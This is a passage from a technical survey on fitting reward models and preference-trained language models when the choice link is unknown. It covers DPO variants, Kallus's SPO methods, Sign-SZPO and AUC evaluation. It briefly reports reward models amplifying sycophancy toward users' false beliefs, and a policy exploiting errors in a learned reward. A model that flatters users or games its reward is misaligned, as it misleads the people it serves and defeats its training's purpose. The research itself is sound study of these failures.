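$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_t(at + w) \mid t\big] \leq s_t(at).$$

The weights $a\theta$ thus fit at least as well as $b$. If the feature differences span the feature space, only one set of weights has the highest log-likelihood, so those weights must be a multiple of $\theta$. As $a$ rises from zero, the expected log-likelihood changes at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}[t(2F(t) - 1)]$. This rate is positive because the better response wins more than half the time, so the multiple is positive and the link affects only its size.

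Paul Ruud gave conditions of this kind for discrete choice models in 1983. In *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, Li and Duan showed that, under appropriate conditions, any maximum-likelihood-type estimator recovers the weights up to a scale factor, even if it assumes the wrong link. Ordinary linear regression has the same property when the average of the features at each value of the index is linear in the index. Duan and Li (1991) credit David Brillinger with that result in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*.

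Liu and colleagues use the argument from Jensen's inequality to reach the root-n rate without estimating the link. Their result covers the logistic and probit losses but not the hinge loss, which has a kink. The ordinary bootstrap also works. They also simulated choices with two correlated features. The table shows the root mean square error of the estimated angle, in radians.

| Feature distribution | Logistic loss, 250 choices | Logistic loss, 1,000 choices | Maximum score, 250 choices | Maximum score, 1,000 choices |
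|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.101 | 0.373 | 0.242 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.342 | 0.218 |
| Laplace | 0.216 | 0.108 | 0.401 | 0.260 |

Quadrupling the data halves the error of logistic training but cuts the error of maximum score by only about 35%, as expected from its cube-root convergence rate. With 1,000 choices and normally distributed features, the error is about 6 degrees for logistic training and 14 degrees for maximum score.

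These figures don't test logistic training under a wrong link, because the simulated noise was itself logistic. Two other losses in the same simulations, the probit loss and a smooth loss known as pseudo-Huber, did not match the noise, and their errors halved too. (Their reported errors are up to 19% lower than those of the logistic loss. This is hard to explain, because the logistic loss was maximum likelihood here, and no regular estimator should beat maximum likelihood in large samples.)

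The proof also requires the choice probability to depend on the features only through the reward gap. The median condition does not guarantee this, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does. Suppose two independent normal features have equal true weights. When the responses differ more in the first feature than in the second, the better response is always the one ahead on the first feature, and annotators always choose it. Otherwise, they choose the better response only slightly more than half the time. Logistic training therefore gives the second feature almost no weight, although the features are normal and the median condition holds. Maximum score estimation would still find equal weights with enough data.

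### Are learned features elliptical?

Some feature differences aren't elliptically distributed. If a feature records whether a response contains code, its difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. The differences in a quality $q$ and its square aren't elliptically distributed either, because they always have the same sign.

Suppose each additional source and each additional worked example adds 1 to the true reward, and annotators answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the logistic link. In half the comparisons, one response has four more sources and the same number of examples. In the other half, one response has one more example and the same number of sources. Logistic training estimates a reward gap of 2.65 for the four sources, or 0.66 each, and 0.89 for the example. If one response has five more sources and four fewer examples than another, its true reward is 1 higher, but its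 estimated reward is 0.23 lower.

The link levels off at large gaps, so logistic training underestimates the weight of a feature that usually differs a lot between the two options. This doesn't happen when the features are elliptically distributed, because each feature then contributes a fixed share of the gap on average, whatever the gap's size.

The features in a language model may come closer to this condition. A weighted sum of many weakly related features tends to be roughly normal, so in high dimensions the average of the features at each value of the index is often close to linear in the index. But the true reward may not be a typical sum, because it could depend heavily on a few features such as length or correctness. Pooling prompts is also a problem, because if answers to one kind of prompt differ mainly in style and answers to another differ mainly in correctness, the pooled feature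 differences have no single elliptical shape, even if those for each kind of prompt do.

Developers could look for such problems by grouping comparisons by their fitted reward gap and plotting the average feature difference in each group. If all the conditions hold, every feature gives a straight line through zero. Curvature would show that at least one condition fails. It wouldn't show how wrong the weights are, though Duan and Li derive a bound on the error for linear regression.

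### Why flexible rewards follow the win rate

Neural reward models are usually more flexible than linear ones. In the extreme case, every response has its own free reward. Suppose each comparison for a prompt pairs two responses drawn independently from the same distribution. Setting the derivative of the expected logistic loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \text{ over } z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big],$$

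where $z$ is a randomly drawn opponent. The left side is the response's true win rate, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted rewards predict. The right side increases with $r(y)$ in the same way for every response, so the fitted rewards rank responses by their win rates.

This win rate is a rescaled Borda count, a score used in voting. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo's paper on chess ratings. With unlimited data and flexibility, the classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained to predict whether a response will win would also rank responses by their win rate.

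When all comparisons share the same link, the ranking is correct even if that link isn't logistic. A response with a higher true reward is more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has a higher win rate. The earlier mistake with D and E happened because the responses faced different opponents.

### When people disagree for reasons the model cannot see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, apply the Borda result to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response's value, logistic training generally ranks responses by their average value, but real disagreements between annotators need not meet that condition.

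In the paper's example, most customers of a company that advises college applicants would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The company's assistant learns in training to leave out the grant, although a minority of customers badly need to know about it. This is the conflict between majority preference and average value described earlier.

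Logistic training can also misrank responses when the majority favours the response with the higher average value in every pair. Suppose people value three responses as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The majority's ranking is A, B, C, which matches the averages. But if all pairs are equally common, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%. The fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. They imply a 58% chance that B beats A, but B actually loses to A 60% of the time.

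If we draw both responses in each comparison from the same distribution, B ranks above A exactly when C makes up more than a fifth of the responses. A language model that writes many versions of C could therefore change whether A or B ranks higher. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It keeps the rewards stable when near-copies are added, but developers must first decide how to measure similarity between responses.

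Each person contributes to a response's Borda count the share of the other responses that they like less, so how strongly they feel matters only through its effect on their rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 had a value equal to their number. The others were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability, so their average value also equalled their number. Option 0.9 has a win rate of only 50%, the same as option 0.4. Logistic training produced rewards that closely followed the win rates, not the average values.

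They also trained a reward model on a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model's input didn't indicate which criterion applied. On prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers, this reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data. This fits the theory, but other ways of pooling the two criteria might produce a similar compromise.

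One remedy tested was to train reward models that output a range of possible values for each response. In the better of two versions, scoring responses by the low end of the range reduced the 25.1% figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

These Borda results assume that each response has its own free reward. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that if the reward is instead linear in fixed features, logistic training can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, so a unanimous pair may have little influence on them if most comparisons involve other feature differences.

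### A misleading average

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study when reward models favour responses that agree with a user's false belief over responses that correct it. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the average reward advantage of agreeing responses equals the average log-odds that they beat correcting ones.

They use an example with four responses to show that the two can have opposite signs when the choice model is wrong. Responses A and B agree with the user's mistake, and C and D correct it. The language model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, which also determine how often each pair appears. Each cell in the table shows how often the row response beats the column response.

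| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (agrees) | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| B (agrees) | | 35.6% | 98.0% |
| C (corrects) | | | 5.6% |

The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, mostly because B beats D 98% of the time. But the fitted rewards favour correction by 0.07. D beats C 94.4% of the time, and C usually beats B, so any reward function that puts B far above D fits other pairs badly. The fitted rewards predict that B beats D only 58% of the time.

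In the example, C usually beats B, B usually beats D, and D usually beats C. This cycle rules out even the median condition, so the wrong link is not the only problem.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the two averages can differ. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the predicted probabilities when an agreeing response meets a correcting one, and suppose all the true and predicted probabilities for these pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$. The average reward advantage of agreeing responses is then at least their average log-odds minus

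$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1 - \delta)}.$$

If the probabilities lie between 20% and 80% and the average error is 2 percentage points, this term is 0.125, so average log-odds of 0.32 would guarantee that the reward favours agreement. In the four-response example, the average error is about 17 points and one probability is 98%, so the term is about 9, too large for the guarantee to be useful.

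## Training neural reward models and language models without a fixed link

Econometricians designed their estimators mainly to find the weights of a linear reward. Estimating a language model's individual parameters in the same way is not worthwhile, because many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Kallus instead asks how close training can bring a language model to the best policy within a KL budget when the link is unknown. He develops three versions of his approach, semiparametric preference optimization (SPO), each of which uses a different way to fit an index without assuming a link.

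### How a policy defines an index

SPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model, and treats the change in each response's log-probability as its reward. For a policy $\pi_\theta$, define

$$h_\theta(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad t_\theta = h_\theta(x, y_1) - h_\theta(x, y_0).$$

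The first quantity is positive if training has made the response more likely. The second is the index of a comparison.

As described earlier, the log ratios $h^*$ of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ equal the true reward up to scale and a constant for each prompt, so $r(x, y) = \beta h^*(x, y) + \lambda(x)$ with $\beta > 0$. The constants cancel within each comparison, which gives

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = F(\beta t^*) = G(t^*), \qquad \text{where } G(u) = F(\beta u).$$

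Changing $\beta$ only stretches or compresses the link $F$. Since $F$ is unknown, the rescaled link $G$ is also an unknown increasing function, and one can fit it without knowing $\beta$.

In the earlier example with three equally likely responses and a budget of 0.57, rewards of 0, 1 and 3 lead to the same policy as rewards of 0, 2 and 6. Under a logistic link, the middle response beats the worst 73.1% of the time in the first case and 88.1% in the second. SPO can arrive at the same policy in both cases by fitting a link twice as steep in the second. DPO has a fixed link, so it would learn log ratios twice as far apart in the second case.

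The argument requires a tight budget, meaning that a policy that always gave the best response would exceed it. It also requires that training can reach $\pi^*$, a condition known as realisability. Kallus extends the argument from the KL divergence to a wider family of divergences by replacing the logarithm in $h_\theta$ with another increasing function.

Training determines $h_\theta$ only up to scale, so the developer must still adjust the policy to the budget. For any $\beta > 0$, there is a policy whose log-probabilities equal, apart from a constant for each prompt,

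$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\beta}\Big) \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The developer chooses the $\beta$ at which the average KL divergence over a sample of prompts equals the budget. This requires no labels, and with $m$ prompts it adds an error of order $m^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Sampling from this mixture exactly is impractical, because a language model generates one token at a time while the formula applies to whole responses. Kallus instead mixes the two models' scores for each next token. This ignores how each token changes the total weight of the possible continuations, so it works best when the trained model stays close to the reference policy.

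### From index error to policy error

An index can differ from the true one by a positive multiple, and by a constant for each prompt, without changing the final policy. Kallus measures whatever error remains after the best such adjustment:

$$\rho(h) = \inf_{a > 0} \Big( \mathbb{E}_x \inf_{b(x)} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \big[ \big(a\, h(x, y) - b(x) - h^*(x, y)\big)^2 \big] \Big)^{1/2}.$$

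Suppose the true log ratios of the three responses are 0, 1 and 3, up to a constant. Learned values of 0, 2 and 6 have $\rho = 0$. Learned values of 0, 2 and 3 have $\rho = 0.46$, because no rescaling makes both gaps correct. After we adjust both sets to a budget of 0.57, the second set puts about 7% of the probability on the wrong responses.

His Theorem 2 turns this into a general bound. If $\pi_{\kappa,\theta}$ is the learned policy after adjustment to a budget $\kappa$, then

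$$\|\pi_{\kappa,\theta} - \pi^*\|_1 \leq C\, \rho(h_\theta)$$

for some finite constant $C$, where the left side is an average difference in probability. Halving the error in the index therefore halves the bound on the error in the policy.

The theorem assumes that the reference policy gives every response it can produce a probability of at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, and $C$ can depend on $\varepsilon$. For a language model, $\varepsilon$ must be tiny, because a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The bound shows which errors matter, but it is unlikely to give a useful number for a real language model.

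### Profiled SPO

PSPO applies Cosslett's likelihood to policies. It chooses the policy and a nondecreasing link together to maximize the likelihood of the observed choices, using isotonic regression to find the best link for each policy. Kallus proves that the resulting policy converges to the optimal one as the data grow, but gives no convergence rate.

The practical version interpolates between the steps of the fitted curve to provide useful gradients. It holds the curve fixed for several gradient updates before refitting it. In the language model experiment, Kallus also mixes in 5% of a logistic link so that the curve is never flat.

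### Orthogonalised SPO

OSPO replaces the step function with a smooth curve. For each policy it estimates $g_\theta(u)$, the chance that $y_1$ wins when the index equals $u$, and then maximises the log-likelihood of the labels under that curve. Klein and Spady did the same for linear rewards.

"Orthogonalised" means that a small error in the curve has little effect. For any given policy, the true $g_\theta$ has the highest expected log-likelihood of all functions of the index, so a small error lowers it only roughly in proportion to the square of that error. If the true probability is 70%, predicting 72% lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.0010 per comparison, and predicting 74% lowers it by 0.0040.

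Kallus proves a rate that depends on how rich the class of possible indices is. Suppose that covering the class with balls of radius $\epsilon$ takes a number of balls whose logarithm grows like $\epsilon^{-p}$. For $p$ between 0 and 2, the error is at most of order

$$n^{-1/(2+p)} + \Gamma \zeta + \zeta^2.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the error in the fitted curve, and $\Gamma$ measures how fast that error changes as the index moves away from the true one. If the curve is not very smooth, an ordinary kernel average can make the last two terms as large as $n^{-1/3}$, which slows the overall rate when $p$ is below 1. With somewhat smoother curves and a suitable local-polynomial fit, both terms shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, so not knowing the link does not affect the rate.

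The proof needs a stronger version of the identification assumption. If some curve nearly predicts the true index from a candidate's index, a straight line must predict it almost as well. Otherwise, a policy with badly distorted gaps could fit the choices almost perfectly.

Like Ichimura's method, OSPO does not determine the sign of the index. After training, the developer checks whether the index correlates positively with the labels and reverses its sign if not. Recomputing every index value after each update would be too slow, so the practical version estimates the curve from recent comparisons stored in memory, using the index values computed when each comparison was added.

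### Ranking SPO

RSPO chooses the policy whose index has the highest AUC, so it doesn't estimate a link. Kallus proves that the AUC falls short of its maximum by at least a constant times the squared distance between the true index and the nearest positive multiple of the learned one. A policy with nearly the highest AUC is therefore close to the optimal policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true index has a density without gaps or spikes.

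The table compares the guarantees for OSPO and RSPO, ignoring logarithmic factors. It assumes that the indices have bounded densities, which lets both rates be expressed in terms of the same $p$.

| Richness of the indices, $p$ | OSPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ |
| 1/2 | $n^{-2/5}$ | $n^{-2/7}$ |
| 2 | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/12}$ |

In the last row, halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO. The bounds are upper limits, so RSPO's actual error may be smaller than its bound.

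None of the rates is informative for a large network. The rate in the first row omits a factor of $\sqrt{v \log n}$, where $v$ measures the size of the class. If $v$ were 10 million, a plausible number of trainable parameters, then $\sqrt{v \log n / n}$ would be about 34 with 100,000 comparisons. This bound is uninformative because a difference in probabilities cannot exceed 1.

### Pairs-of-pairs DPO

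The AUC is a step function of the policy, so RSPO also needs a smooth substitute for gradient training. Write $a_i$ for the winner's lead in comparison $i$, which is now its $h_\theta$ minus the loser's. DPO minimises the first of these losses, and the practical version of RSPO, called pairs-of-pairs DPO, minimises the second:

$$\sum_i \log\big(1 + e^{-a_i}\big), \qquad\qquad \sum_{i,j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(a_i + a_j)}\big).$$

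Suppose the leads in two comparisons are 2 and −1. The DPO loss is 0.13 for the first and 1.31 for the second. Pairs-of-pairs DPO has a term that adds the two leads, and the loss on their sum of 1 is 0.31. As with rank correlation, the larger correct lead offsets the wrong one.

A batch of $B$ comparisons gives $B^2$ terms. The $B$ terms that pair a comparison with itself equal $\log(1 + e^{-2a_i})$, which is the DPO loss with a link twice as steep. These terms make up a quarter of the total in a batch of four but hardly matter in a large batch.

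The theorem for RSPO doesn't cover this loss. The AUC depends only on the order of the indices, while the logistic loss also depends on their sizes. To see what the loss aims for, take two comparisons $u$ and $v$ in which $y_1$ wins with probabilities $p(u)$ and $p(v)$. When exactly one of them has label 1, the odds that it is $v$ are

$$\frac{p(v)\,(1 - p(u))}{p(u)\,(1 - p(v))}.$$

The expected logistic loss is smallest when $t(v) - t(u)$ equals the log of these odds. An index equal to the log-odds of each choice achieves this for every $u$ and $v$ at once, but ordinary DPO has the same target.

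If the link is logistic, a policy can match the log-odds of the choices. Under other links, the log-odds generally don't add up across responses. With 10% random answers, for example, the log-odds were 1.68 for each of two neighbouring gaps but 2.65, not 3.36, for the combined gap. No policy can reproduce all three values, so pairs-of-pairs DPO can only fit them approximately, and the fit depends on the sizes of the gaps as well as their order.

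Kallus notes that general results on ranking losses give a weaker guarantee. If the logistic loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum, the AUC is within order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of its maximum, and the error in the index is at most of order $\epsilon^{1/4}$. This minimum is over all functions of a comparison, including those that no policy can produce, so under a non-logistic link $\epsilon$ may stay above zero however much data there is.

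### The two experiments

Kallus tests the learners with simulated choices, so that he can change the link while the true reward stays the same. In the first experiment, each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers, there are ten possible responses, and the reference policy gives each the same probability. A randomly chosen neural network supplies the true reward. The link is

$$F(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\big(4(t - s)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\big(4(t + s)\big),$$

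which is logistic when $s = 0$. At larger values of $s$, it is as if each annotator had a bias of size $s$ toward one response or the other. The second experiment uses the same formula without the factor of 4. The table shows how often the better response wins.

| Reward gap | First experiment, $s = 0$ | First experiment, $s = 1.5$ | Second experiment, $s = 0$ | Second experiment, $s = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
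| 0.5 | 88% | 51% | 62% | 57% |
| 1 | 98% | 56% | 73% | 65% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 94% | 88% | 80% |

The first experiment trained each learner on 1,000 comparisons and repeated this 1,000 times, with $s$ ranging from 0 to 1.5 and a KL budget of 0.2. All the methods did well when the link was logistic. As $s$ grew, the average true reward of the DPO and pairs-of-pairs DPO policies fell, though small departures from the logistic link had little effect on pairs-of-pairs DPO. PSPO was less accurate, but its results barely changed with $s$. OSPO did best at every value of $s$.

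These conditions suit the theory well. The trained network has the same architecture as the one that supplies the reward, so it can represent the optimal policy, and both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy.

In the second experiment, Kallus trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model from Alibaba with 0.6 billion parameters. The model generated two responses of up to 128 tokens to each of 5,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A larger reward model scored the responses, and Kallus treated its scores as the true reward, rescaled so that the reward differences had a standard deviation of 1. He then simulated one choice for each pair and compared the methods at a KL budget of 0.5.

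The methods again did about equally well with a logistic link, and DPO again got worse as the link moved away from the logistic form. This time pairs-of-pairs DPO was the most stable of the new learners, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisy results. The loss for pairs-of-pairs DPO is the easiest to optimise, which seems to have mattered more here than its dependence on the logistic form.

The link was also closer to logistic in the second experiment than in the first. When the reward gap doubles from 1 to 2, a logistic link doubles the log-odds. With $s = 1.5$, the log-odds grow by a factor of 2.2 in the second experiment and about 12 in the first. Rescaling the log-odds makes no difference after adjustment to the KL budget, so the second experiment was a much milder test of a wrong link.

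The language-model experiment was also very small. Each run took 100 batches of four, so gradient training used at most 400 of the 5,000 comparisons and updated the model 25 times. Kallus repeated each run only four times and evaluated the results on 64 prompts from the same set as the training data. He advises reading the results qualitatively. They show that the methods can train a language model, but they are too few to rank the learners reliably. Neither experiment tests whether people's choices have a common link, because Kallus generated every label from one.

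### Sign-SZPO: improving a policy by majority vote

A developer who can keep asking for new comparisons during training has another option, which is to try small changes to the policy and keep those that people prefer. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, develop a method of this kind for general reinforcement learning tasks. It learns neither a reward nor a link. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ in the space of the policy's $d$ parameters, and form a second policy by moving a distance $\mu$ along it.
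2. Generate $N$ pairs of batches, each pair consisting of $D$ attempts at the task by each policy.
3. Ask annotators which batch in each pair is better.
4. Move the parameters along $v$ if the second policy wins the majority of the votes, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

For small $\mu$, the second policy is better exactly when $v$ has a positive inner product with the gradient of expected reward. Moving toward the winner therefore improves the policy on average, even though the size of the improvement can't be inferred from the votes.

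The assumptions about the link are similar to those of the earlier estimators. The link must be increasing, symmetric and smooth, with a positive slope at zero, and it must apply to the difference in average reward between two batches. The average reward must also vary smoothly with the policy's parameters.

Comparing batches matters because a worse policy can win most single comparisons. Suppose the second policy scores 1 point higher than the current one in 60% of attempts and 5 points lower in the rest. Annotators who rarely make mistakes would prefer the second policy's attempt about 60% of the time. If they compared each policy's average over 25 attempts, they would prefer the second policy only about 1% of the time. But few people could judge the average quality of 25 long responses, as Zhang and Ying acknowledge.

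They prove that after $T$ steps, the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen step is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d}\,\left( \sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\; N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D} \right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of actions in an attempt, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the improvement below which comparisons of batches may favour the wrong policy. It is at most of order $H/\sqrt{D}$. Halving all three terms therefore takes 4 times as many steps, 16 times as many votes per step and batches 16 times as large, which comes to 64 times as many votes and 1,024 times as many attempts. A small gradient also doesn't guarantee a good policy, because training may have stopped at a local optimum.

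The distance $\mu$ needs careful tuning. If it is too large, the gradient no longer predicts which policy is better, and if it is too small, annotators can't tell the policies apart. The best value depends on the unknown link.

The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is the main obstacle to using this method on a whole language model. A random direction in a million-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient, so even if every vote is correct, only about 0.08% of each step's length is along the gradient on average.

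The version for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference includes tests on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with much smaller networks. Zhang and Ying simulated the choices with a logistic link and then with a linear link that levels off at 0 and 1. The table gives the average reward of the final policy over 50 runs. ZPG, their earlier method, uses an assumed logistic link to estimate the size of each improvement. The evolution strategy keeps whichever random variation the annotator prefers, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

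| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| DPO with new comparisons | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model with PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the link changed, Sign-SZPO lost only about 50 points, while ZPG lost 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper. But each step used only one vote, comparing one attempt by each policy, so the experiments didn't test majority voting. ZPG can hardly estimate the size of an improvement from a single vote, so it probably differed from Sign-SZPO mainly in step length, and better tuning might have closed much of the gap. The reward model did badly even when its logistic link was correct, so its low scores are not evidence about the link. Zhang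 and Ying attribute them to a policy that exploited errors in a reward learned from limited data.

### What stands in the way of wider use

Realisability is the hardest of Kallus's conditions to check. If no available policy is optimal, the choices still follow a single-index model, but the true index lies outside the class that training searches. PSPO then approaches the policy with the highest likelihood and RSPO the one with the highest AUC, and these may differ. Kallus points out that either could fit the choices well and still be further from the optimal policy than another available policy, and his theorems don't bound this error.

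DPO has a similar problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates limits on what the policies can represent from properties of the logistic loss, and studies how closely differences in log ratios can approximate the log-odds of the choices. A wrong link can make a close approximation impossible however flexible the policy class is, because the log-odds of choosing A over B and B over C then don't sum to the log-odds of choosing A over C.

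The theory also requires the comparisons to cover the responses that the reference policy produces. A developer can ensure this by drawing both responses in each comparison from the reference policy, as both of Kallus's experiments did. Many preference datasets contain responses from other models instead. Kallus suggests weighting each comparison by how much more likely it is under the reference policy than in the data. If a pair makes up 0.1% of the data but the reference policy would produce it 2% of the time, its weight is 20, so one careless label counts as much as twenty labels with a weight of 1. Capping the weights limits this noise but leaves the pair underrepresented.

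Smoothness conditions can hold and still be of little help. The proofs for OSPO and RSPO require the link's slope to stay above some positive number. In Kallus's first experiment, the slope at zero is 1 when $s = 0$ and 0.01 when $s = 1.5$. The condition holds in both cases, but close comparisons carry almost no information when $s = 1.5$. The same change in slope would make the voting-error term in Zhang and Ying's bound ten times as large.

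Optimisation may be the most immediate problem. Kallus's theorems apply to policies that maximise each objective exactly, while training takes a limited number of gradient steps on an approximation. OSPO has the best guarantee and performed best in the first experiment, but it has to estimate a curve that changes with the policy. That helps explain why the learner with the weakest case for ignoring the link was the easiest to use on a language model.

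### AUC as a measure of reward models

Developers could also keep their usual training loss and use AUC only to choose among finished reward models. This would make sense if AUC predicted the quality of the resulting language model better than accuracy does.

In an early test, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine reward models to label responses to 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of labels with DPO. People compared the trained models on a public website and cast 12,190 votes.

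On questions with checkable answers, AUC predicted the votes better than the other measures did on all five benchmarks. But the best predictor overall was plain accuracy on human-judged pairs. The best correlation was about 0.8, but with only nine reward models, a 95% interval for a correlation of that size runs from about 0.2 to 0.95.

The AUC that Frick and colleagues used measures how well a reward separates correct responses from incorrect ones, whereas the AUC that RSPO maximises measures how well reward differences rank comparisons. Their training method also couldn't show whether the sizes of reward gaps matter. For each prompt, they used the reward model's highest-scoring response out of 16 as the winner and a response of random rank as the loser, so two reward models with the same ranking would have produced identical training data.

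*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used rewards directly in reinforcement learning for agents that fix software bugs. Using either of two reward models to pick the best of several attempts raised the share of solved tasks by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But the models' AUCs for separating successful from failed attempts differed by 0.095. Training improved steadily with the first model but collapsed with the second.

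The first model's scores were also about three times better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual chance of success, so AUC alone may not explain the difference. Shum and colleagues also pooled attempts at different tasks, so a reward model can raise its AUC by recognising which tasks are easy, even though adding a constant to all the rewards for one task doesn't change which policy is optimal.

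Later studies have mostly examined the weaknesses of accuracy as a measure of reward models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that an accuracy benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-$n$ sampling. For reinforcement learning, it mattered whether the reward model and the language model came from the same model family. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's responses differ from those the language model produces in training.

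*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, their verdicts were 73% to 76% accurate, but this accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the language models trained using these reward models. A score based on both the verdicts and the reasons predicted quality better.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) traces part of the problem to counting every wrongly ranked pair equally, although some mistakes do no harm in training and a few help. Accuracy measures that account for each mistake's harm usually correlated more strongly with the trained model's quality, but the correlation could still be weak.

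A direct test of the AUC that RSPO uses would need reward models that have the same accuracy but order the sizes of the gaps differently, like the true and swapped rewards in the earlier example. Training the same language model on each, with the same KL budget, would show whether the difference in AUC matters. All the comparisons used to measure AUC would need to have the same link, because otherwise the wrong reward could have the higher AUC.

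## Whether people's choices fit these assumptions, and which extra data would help

Each assumption about the choice link rules out some sets of choice probabilities, so data can contradict it. The simplest tests use three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. $P(AB)$ denotes the probability that people choose A over B.

### What each assumption rules out

Under a logistic link, the odds $P(AB)/P(BA)$ equal $e^{r(A) - r(B)}$. If we multiply the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, the rewards cancel and the product is 1. Therefore

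$$P(AB)\,P(BC)\,P(CA) = P(BA)\,P(CB)\,P(AC).$$

This is the product rule. Pukdee and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the Bradley-Terry model fits if and only if the odds between any two responses are a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response. The odds must then multiply to 1 around every closed chain of comparisons, however long.

The weaker assumptions give inequalities instead. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time.

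| Assumption | Restriction | How often A must beat C |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | Product rule | 77.8% |
| Common link | Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 70% |
| Normal noise, correlated between responses | Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% |
| Median condition | Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |

A common link implies the second row because A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either. Fang and colleagues note that every model of this kind has this property.

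The third row follows from the formula for correlated normal noise, where each probability depends on the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the difference in noise. The standard deviation for A and C is at most the sum of the other two. The ratio for A and C is therefore at least the sum of the two gaps divided by the sum of the two standard deviations, which lies between the ratios for the other pairs. In the earlier example of the typo and the essays, A beat B 99% of the time, B beat C 58% of the time and A beat C 60% of the time. These rates fit this row but not the one above it. He and Natenzon (2023) describe a class of choices in which strong transitivity fails and moderate transitivity holds. They find that models with moderate transitivity predict new choices considerably better than models with only the weak form.

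A common link also requires the quadruple condition described earlier, and checking it takes more than triples. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60%, C beats D 60%, A beats C 75%, B beats D 80% and A beats D 85%. Every triple satisfies strong transitivity. But A beats B more often than C beats D, so A should also beat C more often than B beats D, and here the rates are 75% and 80%.

### Why the tests need repeated labels

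These restrictions apply to choice probabilities, but a dataset contains only labels. With one label per pair, a pair that A always wins can't be distinguished from one that A wins half the time and happened to win here. Even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, three items with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 will produce a cycle 12.7% of the time when each pair is labeled once.

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, show where the repeats enter. Their test fits the rewards on half the data under a given link, then uses the other half to estimate the squared difference between the true and fitted probabilities. That requires an estimate of $p^2$ for each pair. If one response wins $z$ of $k$ comparisons, then

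$$\frac{z(z-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

has an expected value of exactly $p^2$, but the formula needs $k$ to be at least 2.

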